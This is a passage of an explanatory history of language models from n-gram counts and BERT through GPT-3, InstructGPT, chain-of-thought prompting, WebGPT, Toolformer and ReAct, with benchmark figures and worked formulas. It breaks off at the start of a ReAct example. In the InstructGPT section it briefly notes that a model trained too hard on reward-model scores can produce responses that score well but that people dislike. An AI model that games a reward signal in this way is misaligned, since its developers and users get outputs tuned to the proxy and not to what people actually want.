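# How language models became few-shot learners and then agents: the milestones and the explanations

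## Language models, prompts and agents: the terms and the four stages

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, usually to the word or word fragment that comes next. Such programs now write software, answer questions and run scientific analyses, and most of these abilities are less than ten years old. In October 2018 Google released BERT, which set records on eleven language-understanding tasks. BERT needed a separate labelled dataset and training run for each task, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) says it "could not write a coherent paragraph".

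In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had spent over a week on a genomics project with only high-level human input. The model assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a small model to identify cells that play the same role in distantly related animals. The same underlying model, released with more safeguards as Claude Fable 5, made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day. Stripe, the payments company that owns the code, estimated that a whole team would have needed over two months to do it by hand. People disagree about what caused the change in language models' abilities between 2018 and 2026, and about how large it is.

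### What a language model computes

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The parcel arrived two weeks", a good model puts a large share on "late" and almost nothing on "purple". To produce text, the program picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. (BERT worked differently: its training task was to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, which suited it to reading and not to writing.)

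A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine those probabilities. Training adjusts them so that the model gives real text a higher probability. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) write the goal as maximizing a sum. Each token in a text adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, given all the tokens before it. The loss is this sum with the sign reversed, averaged over tokens, so a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, 2.30 if the probability was 0.1, and zero if it was 1.

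This kind of training needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answer at every step, so developers can run it over billions or trillions of tokens. This first, general round is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the pretrained parameters using far less data, usually for one task or one style of behaviour.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, show how to estimate it. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the total is six:

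training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took an estimated 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The same calculation gives 5.33 × 10²⁰ for the larger version of BERT, so GPT-3 took nearly 600 times as much computation. These estimates leave out attention, the step in which the network relates tokens to one another, but it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total for these models.

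After training, a user gives the model a prompt, which is the text the model continues. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, while some models in 2026 have windows of about a million. A prompt changes the model's output but not its parameters, so it has no effect on the model after it is removed.

### One job done in four ways

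A mail-order firm that receives 40,000 customer messages a month might want to separate the complaints from the rest. The way to do this with a language model has changed several times since 2018. The labels and dates for the stages below are provisional.

| Working label | Rough dates | What the firm supplies | Do the model's parameters change for this job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2018–2019 | Thousands of labelled messages | Yes |
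| Few-shot prompting | 2020–2021 | Five labelled messages in a prompt | No |
| Instruction following | 2022–2023 | A plain instruction | No |
| Agents | 2024–2026 | A goal, tools and access to the inbox | No |

**Fine-tuning.** Staff label several thousand old messages as "complaint" or "other". An engineer takes a pretrained model such as BERT, adds a small output layer for the two labels and continues training on these messages. The program compares the model's score for each message with the staff's label and adjusts the parameters slightly towards the right answer. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. The finished classifier can only do the task it was trained for, so if the firm later wants to sort its complaints by cause, staff have to label messages again and the engineer has to train again.

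**Few-shot prompting** requires no training run. The engineer types out five old messages, each followed by its label, and then a new message followed by a blank. The model predicts what comes next, as it does with any text. Software can compare the probabilities of "complaint" and "other" and choose the more probable label, which is how Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 on multiple-choice tasks. The method is called one-shot when the prompt has one example, and zero-shot when it has only an instruction. GPT-3's context window typically held 10 to 100 examples. With them, the model sometimes matched fine-tuned systems but often fell short. Brown and colleagues called what happens inside the prompt "in-context learning", but left open whether the model learns a new task or recognises one from pretraining.

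**Instruction following.** A model straight from pretraining continues text, and it may well continue an instruction with more instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on requests paired with good responses, and often on people's judgements of its answers as well. Xiao and Zhu give the usual scale as tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, or fewer if the samples are good. The developer does this once, for instructions in general, and the firm then changes nothing. *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) includes a prompt for almost exactly this job: "Identify whether a tweet is a customer complaint or a non-complaint." The prompt adds that the model should reply only with the label. (This version also begins by asking the model to recall the research paper on detecting complaints.)

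Without labelled cases, an instruction has to state the firm's rule for what counts as a complaint, which thousands of staff decisions would otherwise show by example. Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, study the related task of spotting customers who mean to leave. "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" means a lost customer for Swisscom and a new one for Salt. Because the right label depends on which company is asking, they named the company and stated the rule in the instructions to every system they tested.

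**Agents.** Now the firm gives the model the whole job of sorting last month's messages, finding the main causes of complaint, and filing a report in the shared folder. The model's first output is a request to open the inbox. A surrounding program, the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. The model then writes a script to load the messages, and the scaffold runs it. If the script crashes on an unusual attachment, the scaffold adds the error message to the context and the model writes a corrected version. The model labels the messages, checks a sample against the firm's complaints policy, finds that some questions about delivery dates were labelled as complaints, and revises its labelling rule. This loop of outputs and results continues until the report is in the folder.

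In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison had earlier collected 211 definitions from readers, and some widely used definitions are much looser. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speaks of "AI systems that can do work for you independently", which describes what a customer gets but not how the system works. The narrower definition is more useful for a history because anyone can check whether a system has tools and a loop.

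The agent's own parameters stay fixed throughout. If it decides that running a large model over 40,000 messages is wasteful, it may train a small classifier to do the job, much as Mythos 5 trained a small model for its genomics project. The first method in the table is then one step in the last.

"Working for hours or days" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to clock time or to the size of the job. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, measures size. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The week in Anthropic's genomics example is clock time, while the two months in the Stripe example are the time the work would take people.

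### How firm the four stages are

The dates in the table follow Kaliaperumal, who divides the period into four paradigms. The last includes agents and reasoning models (models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering). Observers dispute the labels and the dates, and some place the main division between models that answer immediately and models that reason first.

None of the methods disappeared when the next one arrived. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared them on 16 datasets and found that small fine-tuned models could still beat few-shot prompting of larger ones. Which approach does better depends a good deal on the amount of labelled data. Weisser and Lukassen cite a 2025 comparison by Pecher and colleagues in which fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, though on two-way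 choices like the complaint task they could need thousands to beat a plain instruction.

Weisser and Lukassen's own test, from November 2026, compared 16 "typed decision models", products that return a probability for each permitted answer and no text, with seven prompted language models and two classifiers trained on labelled messages. The six best typed decision models scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on F1, a measure that falls when a system misses real cases or raises false alarms. They matched the best language model and cost at most a fourteenth as much per decision. Several of the products are openly available language models that a vendor has fine-tuned to make decisions, so fine-tuning is still in commercial use eight years after BERT. The messages came from participants in a game-like chat, not from real customers, and a real inbox could well be harder.

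The oldest method, or a later version of it, may still be the sensible choice for one narrow task at high volume. The larger change since 2018 is that people can start many more tasks without collecting any labeled examples.

### What counts as a milestone

Histories of the field rely on a few dozen results, which provide different kinds of evidence. Many are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. For example, BERT scored 80.5% on GLUE, a collection of English-understanding tasks. Researchers can use such scores to compare models from year to year until the benchmark reaches saturation, when the leading models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. Test questions can also leak into the training text and inflate the scores.

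Other milestones are demonstrations, in which a model does something no earlier model had done in public, as in Anthropic's genomics project. A demonstration can show an ability that no existing test covers, but it doesn't give a success rate. Readers hear about the attempt that worked, usually from the company that sells the model, and seldom learn how many other attempts failed.

A change in what people use models for can also be a milestone. One example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made an instruction-following model available to the general public. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts. Use on that scale is hard to fake, but it also depends on price and convenience, so a jump in use may be due more to a new interface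 than to a better model.

The simplest explanation of the change is scale, meaning that developers trained much larger models on more text with far more computing power. A rival explanation is that the new abilities came from changes in method, such as instruction tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and the scaffolds that turn a model into an agent. Sceptics say the milestones overstate the change. They can cite the "evaluation gap" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where systems do better on tests than in practice, and METR's description of its own test tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work.

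## From models trained for one task to few-shot learners, up to 2020

Most early language models were tables of word counts. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous few words in a body of text, the corpus. Usually n was 3, so the model predicted each word from the two before it.

For example, in *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) counted the word sequences in H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*. "The time" occurs 102 times, "the time traveller" 59 times and "the time machine" 30 times. After "the time", a model built from these counts gives "traveller" a probability of 59/102, or 0.58, and "machine" 0.29. All other words share the remaining 0.13.

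Now suppose the model has to score a text that contains "the time zone". If that sequence never occurs in the novel, its count is zero and so is its probability, although it is perfectly good English. One such gap makes the model's loss on the whole text infinite. The standard repair is smoothing, which gives every word a little probability in every context. A simple version is:

P(zone | the time) = (count of "the time zone" + ε × P(zone)) / (count of "the time" + ε)

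Here ε is a constant that the engineer chooses, and P(zone) reflects how common "zone" is in general. This removes the zeros but doesn't use the meanings of words, so seeing "cat" a thousand times doesn't improve the model's estimates for "feline".

More text helps only slowly. A vocabulary of 17,964 words allows 5.8 trillion three-word sequences, and a corpus of 14 million words can contain at most 14 million of them. Most of the 5.8 trillion are nonsense, but a great many are not, and each extra word of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by 17,964.

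### Neural models on small corpora

Researchers compared language models on small standard corpora. A common one was the Penn Treebank, about a million words, mostly from the *Wall Street Journal*. The usual score was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step.

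In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) replaced the table of counts with a neural network. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the network, to improve its predictions of the next word. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors, so the network makes similar predictions from them. If "The cat is walking in the bedroom" is in the training text, the probability of "A dog was running in a room" rises, even if that sentence never occurs there.

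Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on the Brown corpus, 1.18 million words of mixed English, and on about 14 million words of Associated Press news. On the Brown corpus their best model, averaged with a three-word counting model, had a test perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. On the news text the figures were 109 and 117. The gain was smaller there, perhaps because counts are more reliable in a larger corpus, or because the network needed more training than the five passes it got, which took about three weeks on 40 processors. The network had 11.9 million parameters by their formula, and GPT-3 has nearly 15,000 times as many.

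The news network used only the previous five words, but a recurrent network has no fixed window. It processes one word at a time and uses each word to update a list of numbers called the hidden state, which can in principle carry information from any earlier point in the text. Recurrent networks became the default for text in the 2010s and did well at tasks such as machine translation. But each step needs the result of the previous one, which makes it hard to spread the training over many processors. The transformer, introduced in 2017, avoids this problem because its attention layers relate the words in the window to one another directly, so the hardware can process a whole passage at once.

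Engineers could also download word vectors that someone else had computed and build a model for a particular task on top of them. One release of GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, was computed from 840 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as GPT-3's training run used. Very large corpora were therefore in use before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. But GloVe reduced all that text to 300 numbers per word, and those numbers were the same in every sentence, so "board" had the same vector in "room and board" as in "a wooden board".

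### What pretraining changed

The layers above the word vectors were still trained from scratch for each task. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) observed in *GLUE* that most models for text longer than a word were designed for one specific task. Their benchmark combined nine tasks into a single average score, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples, and they expected any system that could not reuse knowledge from elsewhere to fail on the tasks with small ones.

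Four systems from 2018 did reuse it. Each began with a whole network pretrained on unlabelled text, rather than just a list of word vectors. ELMo ran one recurrent network over the text from left to right and another from right to left, which gave each word a vector that depended on its sentence. Engineers then fed these vectors into a separate network built for the task. ULMFiT and OpenAI's first GPT removed most of that separate network, and engineers instead fine-tuned the whole pretrained model. GPT was a transformer of about 110 million parameters that predicted text from left to right.

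BERT kept GPT's method of pretraining followed by fine-tuning but changed the pretraining task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *BERT* that predicting text from left to right limits how well a model understands a sentence, so they trained theirs to fill in hidden words. It had to predict a random 15% of the tokens, most of which were hidden. It was also trained to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and the larger BERT model had 340 million parameters. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors and added only 2,048 parameters for a task with two possible labels.

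The best system with no pretraining above the level of single words scored 63.7 on GLUE, a system using ELMo scored 66.5, GPT scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.5. BERT's advantage was especially clear where labels were scarce. On a GLUE task with 2,500 training examples, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the ELMo system and GPT got about 56% right, not far above chance, and BERT got 70%. Size doesn't explain all of BERT's lead over GPT. Devlin and colleagues built a smaller BERT to match GPT's size, and it averaged 79.6 to GPT's 75.1 on the eight tasks they compared, though BERT also had more text to train on.

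Models learned English during pretraining, so they needed labelled examples only to learn a particular task. But each task still needed its own labels.

### How quickly GLUE and SuperGLUE filled up

By early July 2019, when the GLUE benchmark was about 15 months old, its top score was 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special training. Its makers already had a replacement ready, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They had asked other researchers for harder tasks and chosen eight from about 30 proposals, looking for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and current systems could not. One item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. People got every question of this kind right, while BERT got 71% right.

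Overall, BERT scored 69.0 and people scored 89.8. Always giving the most common answer scored 47.1. A system that averaged GloVe vectors scored slightly lower, at 44.3, even though the vectors were trained on a large amount of text.

The 20-point gap closed quickly. According to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), a Facebook team reached 84.6 in less than three months with RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, followed less than three months later. Its developers reported a score of 88.9 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), though Kaliaperumal lists it as 90.3. On 29 December 2020, a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters passed the human figure with a score of 89.9, as its developers report in *DeBERTa* (2020).

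These results don't mean that machines understood English as well as people did. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautions that a model can beat the human average without beating people on every task. DeBERTa, for example, scored 76.4 to people's 80.0 at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but made up the difference on other tasks. T5 beat people by a wide margin on two reading tasks, but its developers suspected that the scoring rules favoured machine-made answers. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can also pick up accidental patterns that predict the labels, so Brown and colleagues warned that "human-level" scores might exaggerate real ability at the underlying task.

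### GPT-2: attempting tasks without training for them

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on web pages collected by following links. Like the first GPT, it predicted text from left to right, but OpenAI also tested it without fine-tuning. Ordinary web text contains questions followed by answers and sentences followed by translations, so a model that predicts such text well should be able to continue a new question with its answer. To test this, a researcher gives the model a passage, a question and the letter "A", and takes whatever it writes next as the answer.

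GPT-2 could do some tasks without any change to its parameters, but it did them badly. It scored 55 F1 on CoQA, a test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. F1 here measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, and the best systems scored more than 35 points higher. On Natural Questions, a set of real questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-2 got 4%. Researchers called such tests "zero-shot" to mean that the parameters did not change, but Brown and colleagues point out that the prompts often contained worked examples.

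GPT-2 could translate between French and English to some degree, even though its training data contained only about 10 megabytes of French. Its developers had filtered out non-English text to save capacity.

Researchers did not know whether a bigger model would do much better. Within about a year, other laboratories trained models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. Going from 8 to 17 billion raised the score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, by only 1.5 points, and some researchers took this as a sign that making models bigger no longer helped much. But loss was falling smoothly as models grew. Brown and colleagues guessed that the ability to pick up a task from the prompt might improve in the same way, and they designed GPT-3 to test this.

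### The GPT-3 experiment

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually means the largest. All eight had the same 2,048-token context window and trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them shows the effect of size.

About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team cut the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by removing duplicates and keeping pages that resembled higher-quality sources. Most of the rest came from web pages like those used for GPT-2, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. The team used the sources it thought best more often than their size warranted, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered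 Common Crawl text.

Each test came in zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot versions. The few-shot version used as many examples as would fit in the model's input, usually 10 to 100. The team drew them at random from the task's own training set and often chose how many to use by trying several numbers on separate data. They included the one-shot version because people often receive a task that way, with an instruction and a single demonstration. Zero-shot can be unfair even to a person, since someone told to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would not know which columns to include.

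The table gives the largest model's scores on seven of the tests. CoQA and QuAC use F1, and the others use the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, in sequence) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
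| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| QuAC (student–teacher dialogue) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The TriviaQA result surprised many people in the field. The system that GPT-3 beat had been fine-tuned on the task and could search 21 million documents for the answer, while GPT-3 had only its parameters and the prompt. On CoQA, GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt scored more than 26 points higher than GPT-2, though still below the best fine-tuned system.

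### Why the gap between zero-shot and few-shot mattered

Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily across the eight model sizes, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. The widening gap showed that the larger models gained more from the same examples, whereas high scores alone could have meant only that they knew more.

LAMBADA shows this most clearly. A passage can often continue in several sensible ways, and the passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be exactly one word. Brown and colleagues therefore turned the items into fill-in-the-blank sentences and put several completed examples before each one. This cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. With only one example, even the largest model did worse than with none.

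The team also made up tasks that were unlikely to occur in the training text. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Although the instruction described the task, the model evidently needed examples to do it well.

This was the paper's central finding because the models had been trained only to predict the next token, yet they became better at using examples in a prompt as they grew larger. If that continued, a developer could improve performance on thousands of tasks by training one larger model, without labelled data for any of them. That possibility gave laboratories a reason to spend far more on a single training run. Whether this skill counts as learning is a separate dispute.

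The pattern had exceptions. Examples made no clear difference on the original Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to (88.3% with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several), and little difference on a set of school science questions. Brown and colleagues warned against treating the 42-benchmark average as a rigorous measure. The gap can also widen with model size because the small models were guessing on some tests, with or without examples, so a difference could appear only once a model was large enough to do the task.

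With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions, and only about a quarter of four-digit additions. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit problems right and almost everything harder wrong. GPT-3 probably hadn't just memorized the answers. A search of its training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and many of its errors were failures to carry a 1, which suggests it was trying to do the calculation.

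In a demonstration that drew particular attention, the GPT-3 team gave each model three real news articles as examples, plus a headline and subheading for a new one. About 80 people per model then judged whether a person or a machine had written the resulting article. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. These articles were about 200 words long, but a smaller test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%.

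### Where GPT-3 fell short

GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text. On the SuperGLUE task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not help. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at about chance. The full model closed just under half the gap between chance and the best system on the hardest part. Reading comprehension results were uneven. On QuAC, GPT-3 did worse than an older system built on ELMo, and its RACE score was about half that of the best system.

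SuperGLUE as a whole gives the fairest summary. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, or 256 in all. BERT had scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000. Matching BERT with so few labels was a remarkable result, but the best fine-tuned system of the time had 89.0. Anyone who had the labels and wanted the highest score still had good reason to fine-tune. (The team did not fine-tune GPT-3 itself, so the comparison leaves open how well it would have done that way.)

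Brown and colleagues suspected that reading only from left to right caused the weak results. A left-to-right model cannot reread the first sentence in light of the second, as BERT in effect can. Later evidence gives this idea little support. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, by giving it tasks through the prompt. It too scored about 50% on the word-meaning task, so reading in both directions was evidently not enough to do well.

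The same experiment is evidence against the idea that few-shot ability comes only from size. DeBERTa, which dates from the same year as GPT-3, has less than a hundredth as many parameters, but with examples in the prompt it averaged 69.6 on SuperGLUE, close to GPT-3's score. Fine-tuning DeBERTa still added more than 20 points.

### Had GPT-3 already seen the test questions?

GPT-3 was trained on text from the web, where benchmarks also circulate. OpenAI had meant to remove every overlap between the training text and the tests, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. To measure how the overlap affected scores, OpenAI set aside every benchmark question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then compared each benchmark's score on the remaining questions with its original score.

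For a quarter of the benchmarks, the check flagged more than half of the questions, yet most scores barely changed. In three reading tests it flagged over 90% of the questions, but in every case the team inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the question and answer. Two results looked doubtful. Accuracy fell by about three points on a test of everyday physical knowledge, and by slightly less on the Winograd test, where 132 of the 273 items appeared in the training text. The team marked both results with an asterisk and left out several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data.

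This is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that leaked answers do not explain GPT-3's results in general. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, the questions that remained might be easier, which would hide any benefit from leaked answers. A search for matching word sequences also misses reworded questions.

### MMLU

Another benchmark from 2020, MMLU, was much closer to a school or professional exam, with four-option questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five examples in the prompt, compared with 25% for random guessing. According to Kaliaperumal, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8% in late 2024, above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. MMLU is now saturated, and sites that compile benchmark results have stopped counting it.

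In 2020, though, GPT-3 still repeated or contradicted itself over longer passages, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Brown and colleagues doubted that scaling up text prediction would be enough. Prediction gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and they thought a useful assistant might be better understood as taking actions towards a goal. They suggested remedies that included learning from human judgements and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

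## From prompted models to tool-using agents, 2021 to 2024

GPT-3 usually needed examples in its prompt to do a new task well. It also had to answer at once from what was stored in its parameters, and could not look anything up or check its arithmetic. Between 2021 and 2024 researchers worked on these problems, and much of the early work started from GPT-3 or similar models.

### Training models to follow instructions

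A team at Google tried the direct remedy of training a model on instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with a pretrained 137-billion-parameter model and 62 existing datasets. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that described the task in words, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They then fine-tuned the model on the combined data and called the result FLAN.

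To test FLAN fairly, "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and tested each type on a separate copy of the model trained without it. For example, the copy that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another had never trained on that kind of question. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets and GPT-3's few-shot scores on 10.

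A model fine-tuned on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did much worse on new types of task. Instruction tuning helped little with tasks that already looked like text prediction, such as choosing the end of a sentence. It also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up all their capacity.

OpenAI had paying customers, and their requests looked little like these datasets. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used such requests, and about 40 contractors, to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

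1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the models' responses from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 1 responded to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each response, and training adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

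The reward model's scores have a definite meaning. If it gives response A the score a and response B the score b, then its estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Ranking collects this preference data efficiently, because a contractor who puts nine responses in order produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

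The scores are a stand-in for people's judgement. In a test on contractors whose rankings it had not trained on, the reward model predicted the preferred response about 70% of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Training a model too hard on the scores can produce responses that score well but that people dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score when the model's probabilities moved away from those of the step 1 model. It also mixed ordinary pretraining text into step 3, because without that text the step lowered performance on some standard tests, including French-to-English translation.

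Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They also preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

People preferred the small model because it did what they had asked, not because it knew more. On a test built around common misconceptions, it was slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size. Its test prompts came from different customers than its training prompts but resembled them, whereas FLAN was tested on types of task that its training had left out. That may be why the small model did well here while small versions of FLAN did badly. Researchers still dispute whether such tuning adds abilities or only brings out those learned in pretraining.

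### Writing out the steps

A model that follows instructions can still fail at a task with several steps if it answers without working through them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, remedied this without any training by writing out the reasoning in each example of the few-shot prompt.

In one problem from "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022), a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model replied 27. When the examples included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The team wrote eight such examples and used them for four sets of maths problems.

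Chain-of-thought prompting produced its largest gain on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 17.9% to 56.9%. The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the task and paired with a second model to check its answers. On one-step problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting. Small models did not benefit, and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K. Models of that size tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

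Several things could explain the gain, so the team tried variants of the prompt on LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters.

| What the examples contained | LaMDA's score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

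The dots gave the model as many extra tokens to compute with as an equation would, but they didn't help. Reasoning that came after the answer didn't help either, so the examples did more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. The steps had to be in words and come before the answer. Once the model has written "3 apples left", that text is part of its context, and the model can use it to work out the next step.

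A chain like this can still go wrong at any point. The team read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers and found that 46% of the chains were almost right, apart from a slip in arithmetic, a mixed-up symbol or a missing step. When a program recalculated the equations, LaMDA's score rose from 14.3% to 17.8%.

### Giving models tools

OpenAI had already given a fine-tuned GPT-3 a text-only web browser in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). At each step the model received the question, the text of the current page and a summary of what it had done so far. It had to reply with one command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage as a reference. A program carried out the command and showed the model the result, for up to 100 actions. WebGPT was an agent by Willison's definition, and it appeared almost a year before ChatGPT.

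A pretrained model hasn't learned which commands exist, so people had to demonstrate them. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitates its demonstrators would not normally get above 50%, so the comparisons and the 64 attempts probably explain the higher score. All this human work trained the model to use only one tool, almost entirely on one kind of question.

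Meta's Toolformer needed far less human work. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wrote a few examples for each of five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search. A model with 6.7 billion parameters then inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and a program ran them. The team kept a call only if it passed this test:

loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ a fixed threshold

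Here the loss covers the words just after the call. If a text says that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, a calculator call that returns 0.29 makes "29%" much easier to predict, so the call stays. The team fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, the model scored 40.4%, compared with 14.0% for a GPT-3 model about 25 times its size.

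Toolformer could use tools, but not in a loop. In these tests it could make only one call per question, and it had not learned to feed one tool's output into another or to rephrase a search that found nothing useful. It scored 48.8% on the quiz questions in TriviaQA, where a second search might have helped, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3.

### ReAct: thought, action, observation

Four months before Toolformer, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined chain of thought with a loop of actions. It used PaLM with no extra training, prompted with one to six worked examples in which a person had written thoughts between the actions.

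For questions about facts, the model had three actions. It could search for a Wikipedia article and get the first five sentences, look up the next sentence in that article that contained a given word, or finish with an answer. Here is how it might find the birthplace of the author of *The Time Machine*:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
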